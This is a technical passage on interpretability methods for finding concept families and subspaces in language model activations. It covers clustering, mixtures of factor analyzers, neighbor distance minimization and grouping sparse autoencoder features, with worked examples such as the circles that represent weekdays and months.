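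The number of concepts is probably inflated because near-duplicates are counted separately. One list for Gemma 3 4B has 480,798 concepts, far more than the roughly 262,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The method merges two groups only if the tokens they share make up at least 90% of the distinct tokens in the two groups combined. Two groups of 18 tokens that share 17 of them have an overlap of 17/19, or 89%, so they count as separate concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.000 between concepts, but nearly all pairs in such a long list are unrelated, so the average would be close to zero even if every concept had several near-copies.

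A shared sign pattern defines a region, not a line or a subspace. The vectors (1, 9) and (9, 1) have the same signs but point in very different directions. The pattern also depends on the axes. Rotating the space by 45 degrees can make the same two vectors differ in one sign, although the group keeps its shape.

### Why a coherent cluster need not be linear

Closeness shows that the members of a group are alike, but not how they vary. Measure all vectors from the overall average, and write each member of a group as x = μ + e, where μ is the group's average and e is the member's own deviation. Let s² be the average squared length of the deviations, and λ₁, λ₂, … the parts of s² that lie along the group's principal components, from largest to smallest. Then

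coherence = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

linear fit = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / s²

The first ratio is roughly the average cosine between two members. It depends on the total variation s² but not on its direction. The second is the share of that variation that k dimensions capture, and it would stay the same if the group moved or all its deviations doubled. Here are three invented groups, with k = 1:

| Group | ‖μ‖² | s² | Directions of variation | Coherence | Linear fit |
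|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short line | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Small ball | 9 | 1 | 50, equally | 0.9 | 2% |
| Long line | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

A search for nearby vectors would tend to return the short line and the ball but miss the long line. K-means and Ward's criterion are both designed to keep s² small, regardless of how it is divided among directions.

With real categories, too, a model can separate one category from others without arranging its members as people would. Shani and colleagues compared models' similarity scores with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as how typical a robin is of birds. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. This comparison did not test linearity.

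Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, looked for order inside clusters. They linked each token's input embedding to its nearest neighbours and looked for tightly connected groups in the resulting network. Several of the groups consisted of numbers. They then tested whether each number was among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before it and the number after it. In the ALBERT model, this was true of 96% of years between 1816 and 2021, 89% of numbers up to 100 and 71% of those between 300 and 400. By chance, it would be true of far fewer than 1%. But because the test involves only close neighbours, it can't distinguish numbers on a line from numbers evenly spaced along a circle or a spiral.

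### Fitting a line or subspace inside each cluster

Finding linear groups this way requires a second step after clustering:

1. Average the activations for each word in the cluster, so that common words don't dominate and no word can appear in both the fitting and the test data.
2. Set aside some of the words, for example one in five.
3. Use PCA on the rest to find their average μ and the k directions W along which they vary most.
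4. Measure how much of the variation among the held-out words these directions capture.

For step 4, the score is

1 − Σ‖(x − μ) − WWᵀ(x − μ)‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where the sums run over the held-out words. The numerator measures how far they are from the fitted line or subspace, and the denominator how far they are from the average. This should be done with the original activations, not UMAP's coordinates.

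Small clusters need to be tested on words left out of the fit, because PCA can appear to find structure in a few random vectors. With 20 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, PCA finds 19 directions of roughly equal variance, so the top five capture more than a quarter of the total. On new random vectors, the same five directions capture only about 0.1%. If the words are supposed to lie in order along a line, the test should also check that a held-out word lands in the right place. For example, 1950 should still fall between 1949 and 1951 on a line fitted without it.

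Clustering can make a group look linear when it isn't, because it can cut a curve such as the circle of months into short, nearly straight pieces. Testing the fit on held-out words doesn't fully protect against this, because if the curve has many points, the held-out ones in each piece will fit the line fitted to that piece almost as well as the rest. A program should repeat the fit after merging neighbouring clusters, to see whether they share one line or belong to a curve.

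None of these clustering studies took this second step. Dalvi and colleagues, Shani and colleagues and the LessWrong author assessed which words or snippets belonged together. Specht and colleagues measured density, Nalagatla and colleagues measured shared signs, and Rumbelow measured how closely the members of a cluster pointed in the same direction. Khatir and colleagues came closest with their number test, but they did not fit a line or hold back any numbers for testing. The share of clusters that are linear is therefore unknown in all of these studies.

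### Linear groups that clustering misses

Even a careful second step can't recover a group that the clustering has already broken up. Suppose that the six dogs and cats from the earlier example had these coordinates for size and species instead:

| Size | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Chihuahua (0, 1) | House cat (0, 0) |
| Medium | Beagle (5, 1) | Lynx (5, 0) |
| Large | Mastiff (10, 1) | Tiger (10, 0) |

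The two species still lie on parallel lines ordered by size, but each dog is 1 away from the cat of its size and at least 5 away from the nearest other dog. Clustering with Ward's criterion first merges the Chihuahua with the house cat, the beagle with the lynx and the mastiff with the tiger, and k-means with three clusters gives the same pairs. Fitting a line to each pair would find neither the line of dogs nor the line of cats. HDBSCAN can follow a long line if points fill it densely, but not if the gaps between them are wider than the distance to the next line.

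Overlapping groups disappear for a related reason. Rumbelow points out that clusters form around whatever contributes most to the activations. Suppose each colour, language and grammatical role has its own direction, all at right angles to each other, with a weight of 3 for colour, 2 for language and 1 for grammatical role. If two words differ in a property, that adds twice the square of the property's weight to the squared distance between them, which is 18 for colour, 8 for language and 2 for grammatical role. A French word for "red" is then closer to the English word "red" than to a French word for "blue".

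With ten colours, two languages and three roles, a coarse search returns ten clusters, one for each colour. A finer search splits these by language into 20, and a still finer one splits them by role into 60. The French words are then spread across 30 clusters. No level of the search puts them together, even though the direction for "French" is the same in all 30. Letting each word belong to several clusters would not fix this, because French words for different colours are still far apart. A search could instead learn the groups and their subspaces together, as some existing models do.

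## Can a vector space be divided into low-dimensional subspaces without labels?

There are two ways to divide a space into subspaces. In a union model, each vector lies near one of many subspaces. For example, animal words might lie near one plane and colour words near another. In a sum model, every vector is a sum of parts, one from each of several subspaces.

Suppose a language model stores the colour and number of phrases such as "red apples" in three dimensions:

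| Property | Direction |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) |
| Plural | (0, 0, 1) |
| Singular | (0, 0, −1) |

The colours lie in the horizontal plane, and the numbers lie on the vertical axis. If each activation encoded only a colour or only a number, every point would be in that plane or on that axis, as in a union model. But if each activation encodes both, with varying strengths, "red apples" might be 0.7 × red + 0.4 × plural = (0.7, 0, 0.4), which is neither in the plane nor on the axis. The points then fill parts of three vertical planes, one for each colour, that meet along the vertical axis.

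A method that assumes a union would return those three vertical planes, while one that assumes a sum should return the colour plane and the number axis. The example is adapted from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025), which develops a method for sums.

### Fitting several subspaces at once

The simplest method for unions is k-subspaces, which is k-means with lines, planes or larger flats in place of centres. The user picks the number of flats and their dimension. The program assigns each vector to the flat with the smallest squared distance,

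‖(x − μₖ) − WₖWₖᵀ(x − μₖ)‖²

then refits each flat to its vectors with PCA, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

This can recover groups that k-means splits, such as the dogs at (0, 1), (5, 1) and (10, 1) and the cats at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0) in the earlier example. Two lines can cover all six points only if one passes through the dogs and the other through the cats, so the correct grouping is the only one with zero error.

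However, the program may not reach that grouping. Suppose it starts with the Chihuahua and the house cat in one group and the other four animals in a second. PCA fits a vertical line through the two small animals and a horizontal line halfway between the remaining dogs and cats. Every animal is already closer to its own group's line than to the other, so the program stops with a squared error of 1. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest error.

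Even the best run would miss groups whose dimension differs from the chosen one. If the program fits planes instead of lines, a single plane holds all six animals. The program also misses overlapping groups, because it can assign France to only one flat. It must assign every vector to a flat, even those that fit none, and in a vocabulary where most words belong to no linear group, these vectors could shift every flat away from its correct position.

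### Writing each vector in terms of the others

Sparse subspace clustering, from Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, doesn't need to know the dimensions in advance. It relies on the fact that a vector in a two-dimensional subspace is a combination of just two others from that subspace, whereas a combination of vectors from elsewhere usually needs more. For each vector xᵢ, the program finds the weights cᵢⱼ that minimise

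Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ| subject to xᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼ and cᵢᵢ = 0

The program minimises the sum of absolute weights instead of the number of vectors used, which would be much harder. It then builds a graph in which the link between vectors i and j has strength |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|, and spectral clustering cuts this graph where the links are weakest.

For example, suppose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) lie in the horizontal plane, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) lie on the vertical axis. The third vector is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and each of the last two is −1 times the other. No link connects a vector in the plane to one on the axis, so the graph splits into the two correct groups.

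*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* gives conditions under which this works. They depend on the affinity between two subspaces,

√(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_d)

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces' most closely aligned directions. Affinity is 0 for subspaces at right angles and √d for identical d-dimensional ones. If the vectors are spread evenly within their subspaces, *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011) shows that the method succeeds when the affinity is below a fixed fraction of √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

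Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space easily meet this condition, since their affinity is about 0.16 and the maximum is 3.16. But subspaces for related concepts can have a much higher affinity. If every capital differs from its country by the same offset, the countries and the capitals vary in the same directions, so their affinity is close to the maximum. The theorem then offers no guarantee for countries and capitals, a pair of groups we would especially want a search to find.

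Groups that don't pass through the origin cause another complication. *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?* (2020) gives the example of a line in a plane. The line has one dimension, but if it doesn't pass through the origin, linear combinations of its points fill the whole plane. The standard fix is to require the weights in each combination to add up to 1, which restricts the combinations to the line.

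Even with this fix, the method links dogs to cats. The Chihuahua equals 2 × beagle − mastiff, which has a total absolute weight of 3. But it also equals beagle + ½ house cat − ½ tiger, which has a total of 2, so the program links the Chihuahua to two cats. The same thing happens to the mastiff, the house cat and the tiger. In the finished graph, 40% of the total link strength joins a dog to a cat.

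The method would therefore tend to mix parallel groups. It would also have difficulty with very small groups, because a vector needs enough others from its own subspace to rebuild it. Very large datasets would be a problem too. Ten thousand concept vectors need a table of 100 million weights, which is manageable, but 100 million activations would need 10¹⁶ weights. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) used sparse subspace clustering to find multidimensional concepts in image models.

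### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers is a union model that scales to large numbers of activations. The statistical method dates from the 1990s, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. It treats each activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are the directions of variation within that region, z holds the activation's coordinates along those directions, and ε is noise. The coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, so a region thins out with distance from its centre, whereas a flat goes on forever. The noise is independent in each dimension, with variances Ψ that all regions share. Region k is therefore a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, with covariance

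Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

and the density of the whole space is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of region k and N is the Gaussian density.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Every region had ten directions, a compromise between fit and computing resources. The largest mixture for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to get the starting centres, then used gradient descent on 100 million activations to minimise the average of −log p(x), which adjusts the regions and their subspaces together.

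After training, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an activation came from region k:

rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

The most probable region for an activation can differ from the one with the nearest centre. In a two-dimensional example, suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with one direction of variation W = (4.9, 0) and a noise variance of 1. Its total variance is then about 25 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B is centred at (8, 0) and has the same noise but no direction of variation. The activation (5, 0) is closer to B's centre, so k-means would put it in B, but it is three standard deviations from B's centre and one from A's. If the two regions have equal weights, the activation belongs to A with a probability of 92%.

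The best estimate of its coordinate in A is

z = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ) = 0.98

which puts it at 0.98 × (4.9, 0) = (4.8, 0). The mixture treats the remaining 0.2 as noise. The individual columns of W have no special status, since rotating them among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged. Only the subspace they span is meaningful.

### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions in Llama and Gemma cover a wide theme, and others cover a single word. One broad region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, and moving along three of its directions favoured fantasy, television and spy stories. A narrow region contains uses of the word "National", and its directions distinguish historic registers, sports leagues and government committees.

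Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label samples of the regions, based on typical contexts for each. Gemma's regions were more often narrow, especially in the larger mixtures, whereas most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The directions in broad regions more often reflected meaning, and those in narrow regions more often reflected grammar or form. Three human annotators agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini on which regions were broad. They agreed much less about the directions, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

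A concept family may cover several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood for emotions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. There was no comparison with randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how many of these matches a lenient judge would also find between regions that are not neighbours.

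The mixtures also show how well low-dimensional flats fit the clusters, which the studies of nearby vectors did not measure. On 10 million Wikipedia activations, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with the same number of regions, so adding ten directions per region removed about a quarter to a third of the error. Most of the variation within a region still lies outside its ten-dimensional subspace, so a typical region is not close to ten-dimensional. A stricter test would compare the mixture with one that uses the same ten directions in every region, since activations may vary a lot along the same few directions everywhere.

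### Whether the regions matter to the model

In localisation tests, researchers change part of an activation and check whether the intended piece of information changes in the model's output. Shafran and colleagues used RAVEL, which covers facts about cities, and a multiple-choice task (MCQA) in which the target is the position of the right answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Raw coordinates" means using labels to select from the model's own coordinates, and the last column is for a subspace learned entirely from labels.

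| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Raw coordinates | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
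| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat SAEs on all eight tasks. Shafran and colleagues trained separate mixtures for this benchmark, with 25 to 250 regions, on its own examples instead of using the large mixtures trained on general text. They also used labels to select the relevant parts. The scores therefore show that regions and their subspaces are useful units, but not that an unsupervised search would have found "continent".

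Further tests on Gemma compared the contributions of the mixture's separate regions and its subspaces. Using only the regions' centres left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged but lowered the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyzer, which has one subspace and no separate regions, did as well as the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35% on multiple choice. Either separate regions or a subspace was therefore enough for facts about cities, but finding the position of the answer required both.

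The steering experiments did use the large mixtures. Shafran and colleagues moved an activation towards a region's centre,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

while the model continued the text "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuation expressed the region's theme and how fluent it was. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with one of Llama's two layers as an exception. Prompting and a steering method trained on labels did better than all the unsupervised methods. Because this experiment used only the centres, it provides no evidence about the subspaces, which the genre and "National" examples support only anecdotally.

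A mixture of factor analyzers would miss shared offsets because the model does not connect the directions in one region with those in another. If countries and capitals fall into separate regions, someone has to compare the regions' centres and match their members to find the offset. French words for different colours would similarly remain in different regions. Splitting an activation's probability between two regions does not solve this, because the probabilities measure uncertainty about which region it came from, not membership in both.

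The method could also miss rare groups. With 32,000 regions and 100 million activations, the average region covers about 3,000 activations, so a few dozen uses of the names of Swiss cantons would probably be absorbed into a broader region. The maps for hierarchies worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, far more than the ten in a region. The circle of months needs only two dimensions, so it could fit in one region, but the k-means initialization may already have split it between several.

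### Affine subspaces for concepts chosen in advance

Finding a subspace is easier once someone has picked the concept. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models concepts with many values as affine subspaces. To test one, it samples points from the subspace and uses them to steer a language model. The outputs should be about the concept and cover its full range.

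Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compare ten methods in this way on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each member, such as a sentence about the Great Pyramid that ends in "Egypt", and the activation just before the final word served as the data. The methods need different amounts of supervision:

| Method | Text used for fitting | Labels |
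|---|---|---|
| PCA, factor analysis | Sentences about the concept | None beyond the choice of sentences |
| Differences between averages, linear probes | Sentences about the concept | Which member each sentence ends with |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, SAE | General text | Examples with and without the concept, to pick the region or features afterwards |

None of the ten methods could discover that animals form a group, because a person always supplies the concept, before or after fitting. Even PCA, which uses no labels, starts from sentences that are all about animals. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) leaves out unsupervised methods because researchers cannot use them to study a concept chosen in advance.

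To steer the model, Appapogu and colleagues sampled points Wz + b around the average b of the concept's activations and moved the model's activation towards each one. A judging model rated whether the output mentioned the concept, whether it was fluent and whether it still followed the original instruction. They also scored how many different members and categories appeared across the outputs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, with a maximum of 2. Gemma 3 1B had these averages:

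| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Affine subspaces, five methods | 1.54–1.59 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Single direction, difference between averages | 1.04 |
| SAE features | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.98 |

When Appapogu and colleagues kept the fitted directions but moved the subspace to the origin, scores fell in all four models. In Gemma 3 1B, moving in random directions around the average was nearly as good as using the fitted subspace, so most of the benefit came from knowing where the concept is, not how it varies. Random directions did much worse in the other three models, so the fitted directions must matter there. The test provides little evidence of how many dimensions a concept has, because scores changed little between one dimension and 16. In larger models, prompting beat every other method overall.

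For days of the week, the mixture scored between 1.34 and 1.55 in three models but only 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the affine subspaces scored 1.75 to 1.81. The mixture had to represent the concept with a single region out of 9,000, and perhaps no single region in Llama covered the activations that come before the names of days. If so, the structure existed, but the unsupervised division had split it up or merged it with something else.

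Fitting an affine subspace to a chosen concept can recover lines, planes and flattened curves. But it can't find groups that nobody has thought of, and it returns a subspace even for an arbitrary list of words, because PCA always produces some directions. Like a mixture model, it also ignores how the members of one group correspond to those of another.

### Splitting each activation into independent parts

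Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization, is designed to divide a vector space into subspaces that together make up the whole space. It suits a model whose properties fall into groups, where properties in the same group are mutually exclusive and different groups vary independently. For example, a phrase can't be both singular and plural, but either number can go with any colour. Properties in the same group can share a small subspace because they never have to appear together. Properties from different groups do appear together, so training should make their subspaces closer to orthogonal.

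The method looks for an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances. It splits the coordinates of each rotated activation Rh into blocks h⁽¹⁾, h⁽²⁾ and so on, each of which represents a subspace. It then minimises the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, measured separately in every block:

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ≠ₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₘ⁽ˢ⁾‖

The toy example shows why this works. If every property has a strength of 1, there are six possible activations, one for each combination of colour and number. When one block holds the horizontal plane and the other holds the vertical axis, every activation has an exact match in each block, so the total is 0. For example, "red apples" matches "red apple" in colour and "green apples" in number.

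Now suppose that the first block holds the x and z coordinates and the second holds the y coordinate. In the first block, green and blue still match because they have the same x coordinate. But the two red activations are 1.5 away from their nearest neighbours, which raises the average distance to 0.5. This block mixes part of the colour with the number, so an activation has a close neighbour only if another activation matches it in both.

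A more general justification comes from information theory. Nearest-neighbour distances provide an estimate of entropy, which measures how spread out the data are. The total correlation between the blocks is

H(h⁽¹⁾) + H(h⁽²⁾) + … − H(h)

and equals zero when the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the last term, so making the data more concentrated within each block also makes the blocks more independent. Huang and Hahn minimise the distances themselves, not their logarithms as the entropy formula would suggest, because taking logarithms didn't help.

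The number and size of the blocks are also unknown, so the program starts with many small blocks of equal size. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every two blocks (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and divides it by their combined number of dimensions. It merges pairs that score above a threshold and continues training. It stops when no pair is above the threshold.

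Huang and Hahn first tried this on small networks where they knew the true groups of properties. In one, 40 properties in two groups of 20 shared a 12-dimensional space. The program started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional ones, each depending almost entirely on one group. It also recovered four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 properties. With 160 properties in 32 dimensions or 400 in 64, the result was close but imperfect, because the rotation sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block.

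### Blocks in GPT-2 and larger models

GPT-2 Small has no known list of true groups, but researchers had already worked out how it performs two tasks, including which information it needs at which layer. One task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is choosing a plausible end date for an event that began in, for example, 1732. Huang and Hahn replaced one block of an activation with the same block from a sentence where the needed information was different, and measured how much the output changed.

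If a block really corresponds to the information, replacing it should have a large effect and replacing the others almost none. Huang and Hahn measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For S blocks with effects Δ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

It is 0 if all effects are equal and close to 1 if a single block has the whole effect. They also divided the effects by each block's dimension and by its variance, so that a method could not score well just by putting nearly everything in one large block. These are the averages over five tests and all three versions of the score:

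| How the space was divided | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest variance in the smallest block | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest variance in the smallest block | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.21 |

In the test with dates, replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. The block with the next largest effect lowered it by only 5. The program had found these blocks without any information about the two tasks.

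The score of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 combinations of settings using the same five tests that produced the score. But the median was 0.63, and 22 of the 24 combinations beat the SAE clusters' score of 0.56, so the advantage doesn't depend on one combination. With OpenWebText instead of MiniPile as the training text, the highest score they report is 0.61.

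Huang and Hahn also looked at which inputs had similar values in each block. In layer 4, one block consistently encoded the current token, and others encoded the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. Some of the smaller blocks had no clear interpretation.

The paper also tested conflicts between memory and context in two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, using prompts stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model could use its memory that the prize was in physics, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it could copy the false statement from the prompt. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from GPT-2 because the larger models' internal mechanisms are not known in detail.

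### From blocks back to groups of concepts

A sum model can group the French words that clustering by nearby vectors separated. Colour, language and grammatical role were at right angles in that example, so neighbor distance minimization should put them into separate blocks. All French words are then at the same point in the language block, whatever colours they name. Shared offsets should also become visible. If "capital city" has its own block, every country differs from its capital by the same step in that block and not at all in the others.

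The method returns blocks, so someone still has to cluster the vectors within each block to get groups of concepts such as "French words". It also uses one rotation for the whole space, so a property that matters only for a few inputs contributes very little to the average distance, and the learned rotation may not capture it.

Small subspaces are also hard to find. The search in GPT-2 started with blocks of 32 dimensions and could only make them larger, so a line that orders animals by size, or the plane that contains the months, would share its block with at least 30 other dimensions. Properties that depend on each other are also hard to separate. Fruits have typical colours, so the program might merge the blocks for fruit and colour even if the model uses them separately. No rotation could give each of Bushnaq's thousand animals its own direction at right angles to all the others, because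 the animals share only 50 dimensions.

Places and people should end up in the same block because they are mutually exclusive: a name usually refers to one or the other. Yet Sakata and colleagues found that the directions for the place and people hierarchies lie in largely different subspaces. Union models describe this kind of block, in which each vector belongs to one of several subspaces. A search could use neighbor distance minimization to split the space into blocks, then k-subspaces or a mixture of factor analyzers to look for separate groups inside each block.

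## Can sparse autoencoder features be grouped into concept families?

Like neighbor distance minimization, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats each activation as a sum of parts, and it can learn far more directions than the space has dimensions. But each SAE feature is a single direction, and a family such as the months needs at least a plane. SAEs usually cover such a family with many features, so finding the family requires identifying which features belong together.

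### Why one concept takes up many features

Training an SAE can favor extra features for the same concept, an effect known as feature splitting. Suppose the part of an activation that encodes the month can point in any direction in a plane and always has length 1. Two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), can rebuild the point (0.71, 0.71) perfectly with strengths of about 0.71 each, which add up to about 1.41. A third feature that points straight at (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it alone with a strength of 1. If the SAE's penalty is the sum of the strengths, the third feature lowers the penalty from 1.41 to 1, even though it doesn't make the reconstruction more accurate.

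Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a concept fills a sphere in its subspace evenly and the penalty is not too large, then adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the best achievable loss. They also give a lower limit on the number of features an SAE needs if it can use only k of them at once for a concept with d dimensions, where k is less than d:

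N ≥ C · (t / ε)^((d − k)/k)

t is the length of the concept's part of the activation, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant that depends on d, k and the range of directions the concept covers. With one active feature at a time, covering a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 32 features, and covering it to within 0.01 takes 315. In three dimensions, a tenfold smaller error takes about a hundred times as many features. If the SAE can use d features at once, d directions are enough, but the penalty is still lower with more.

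Engels and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained small SAEs on points from a single circle. An SAE with two features used both for every point. An SAE with ten features spread them around the circle and used only some for each point, which cut the sparsity penalty from 1.93 to about 1.27. The ten features landed at different places on the circle in two training runs, since no set of directions is more natural than another.

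In real models, features that each cover part of one curve can look like separate concepts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two such features in Llama 3.1 8B. One, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of a curve of temperatures, and the other, for extreme heat, fires at the opposite end. Neither label shows that the two features belong to one ordered scale.

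### Linking features by direction

Engels and colleagues developed a search that puts the pieces back together:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the directions of every two SAE features.
2. Link similar features and split the resulting network into groups.
3. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from one group's features only, skipping activations on which none of them fires.
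4. Use PCA on the rebuilt activations and test whether they form a shape that cannot be split into simpler parts.

The third step removes everything else the activation encodes. For example, "Monday" in a sports report may activate features for weekdays, sport and news, but the rebuilt activation for the weekday group contains only the weekday part.

The method can put dissimilar features in the same group if a chain of similar features connects them. On a circle, opposite features have a cosine of −1, but each feature has close neighbours on both sides, so the links connect the whole circle into one group.

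Spectral clustering sorted about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 groups. It was too slow for the 65,536 features of the Mistral 7B SAE, so a simpler method linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and took each connected set of features as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups with between 2 and 1,000 features each. The weekday features stayed together as a separate group over a fairly wide range of cutoffs, but a lower cutoff made them part of one huge group and a higher one split them up.

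### Testing whether a group can be split

A group of features may span a plane just because it contains two unrelated properties. Engels and colleagues therefore call a many-dimensional feature f reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Latitude and longitude are their example, on the assumption that one says nothing about the other. A feature is a mixture if some of its points have b fixed at zero while the rest lie elsewhere:

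p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

Here, w is the share of points with b = 0, δ(b) puts all of their probability at b = 0, and the last p(a, b) is the distribution of the remaining points. An example would be dog breeds that each have their own direction, so that a dog activates only one direction.

Real activations never satisfy these equations exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

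S(f) = min I(a; b)

A low value means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

The maximum is over all directions v and shifts c, E is the average over the points, and ε sets the width of the band, usually 0.1. A high value means that many points lie near one line, as they would if they belonged to a simpler feature. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. Three simple shapes show why both scores are necessary:

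| Points | S | M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled square | 0 | Low | Separable: two independent coordinates |
| Cross, with half the points on each arm | Above 0 | Just over 0.5 | Mixture: two lines |
| Circle | High | Low | Irreducible |

On a circle, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical coordinates, and this holds for any rotation of the axes. The weekday group in GPT-2 had an S of about 0.95 bits and an M of about 0.48, meaning that nearly half of its points fell inside one band. Typical groups scored worse on both measures.

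### Circles for days, months and years

In GPT-2, the search found groups in which the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The circles for days and months were clearest in the second and third principal components because the first mostly reflected how strongly the features fired. The full shape was closer to a cone than a flat circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Words for the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

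Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by (1 − M) · S. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining the two scores, days and years came 8th and 12th, but months dropped to 105th. They had already found the circles by looking through plots of about 500 groups, so the ranking shows that the scores match human judgement in these three cases. Someone using the first ranking to search would have had to examine 28 groups to find all three circles.

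Some of the other 25 groups in the top 28 may be meaningful in a way nobody has recognised, or the scores may simply be high for shapes that have nothing to do with meaning. The researchers inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral and found no clear examples besides days and months. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by this kind of clustering.

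### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it cannot do these sums and got only 8 and 10 right.

They then fitted a linear map from the five main principal components of the activations at the day's token to the points

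(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the model reads the day from the position on the circle.

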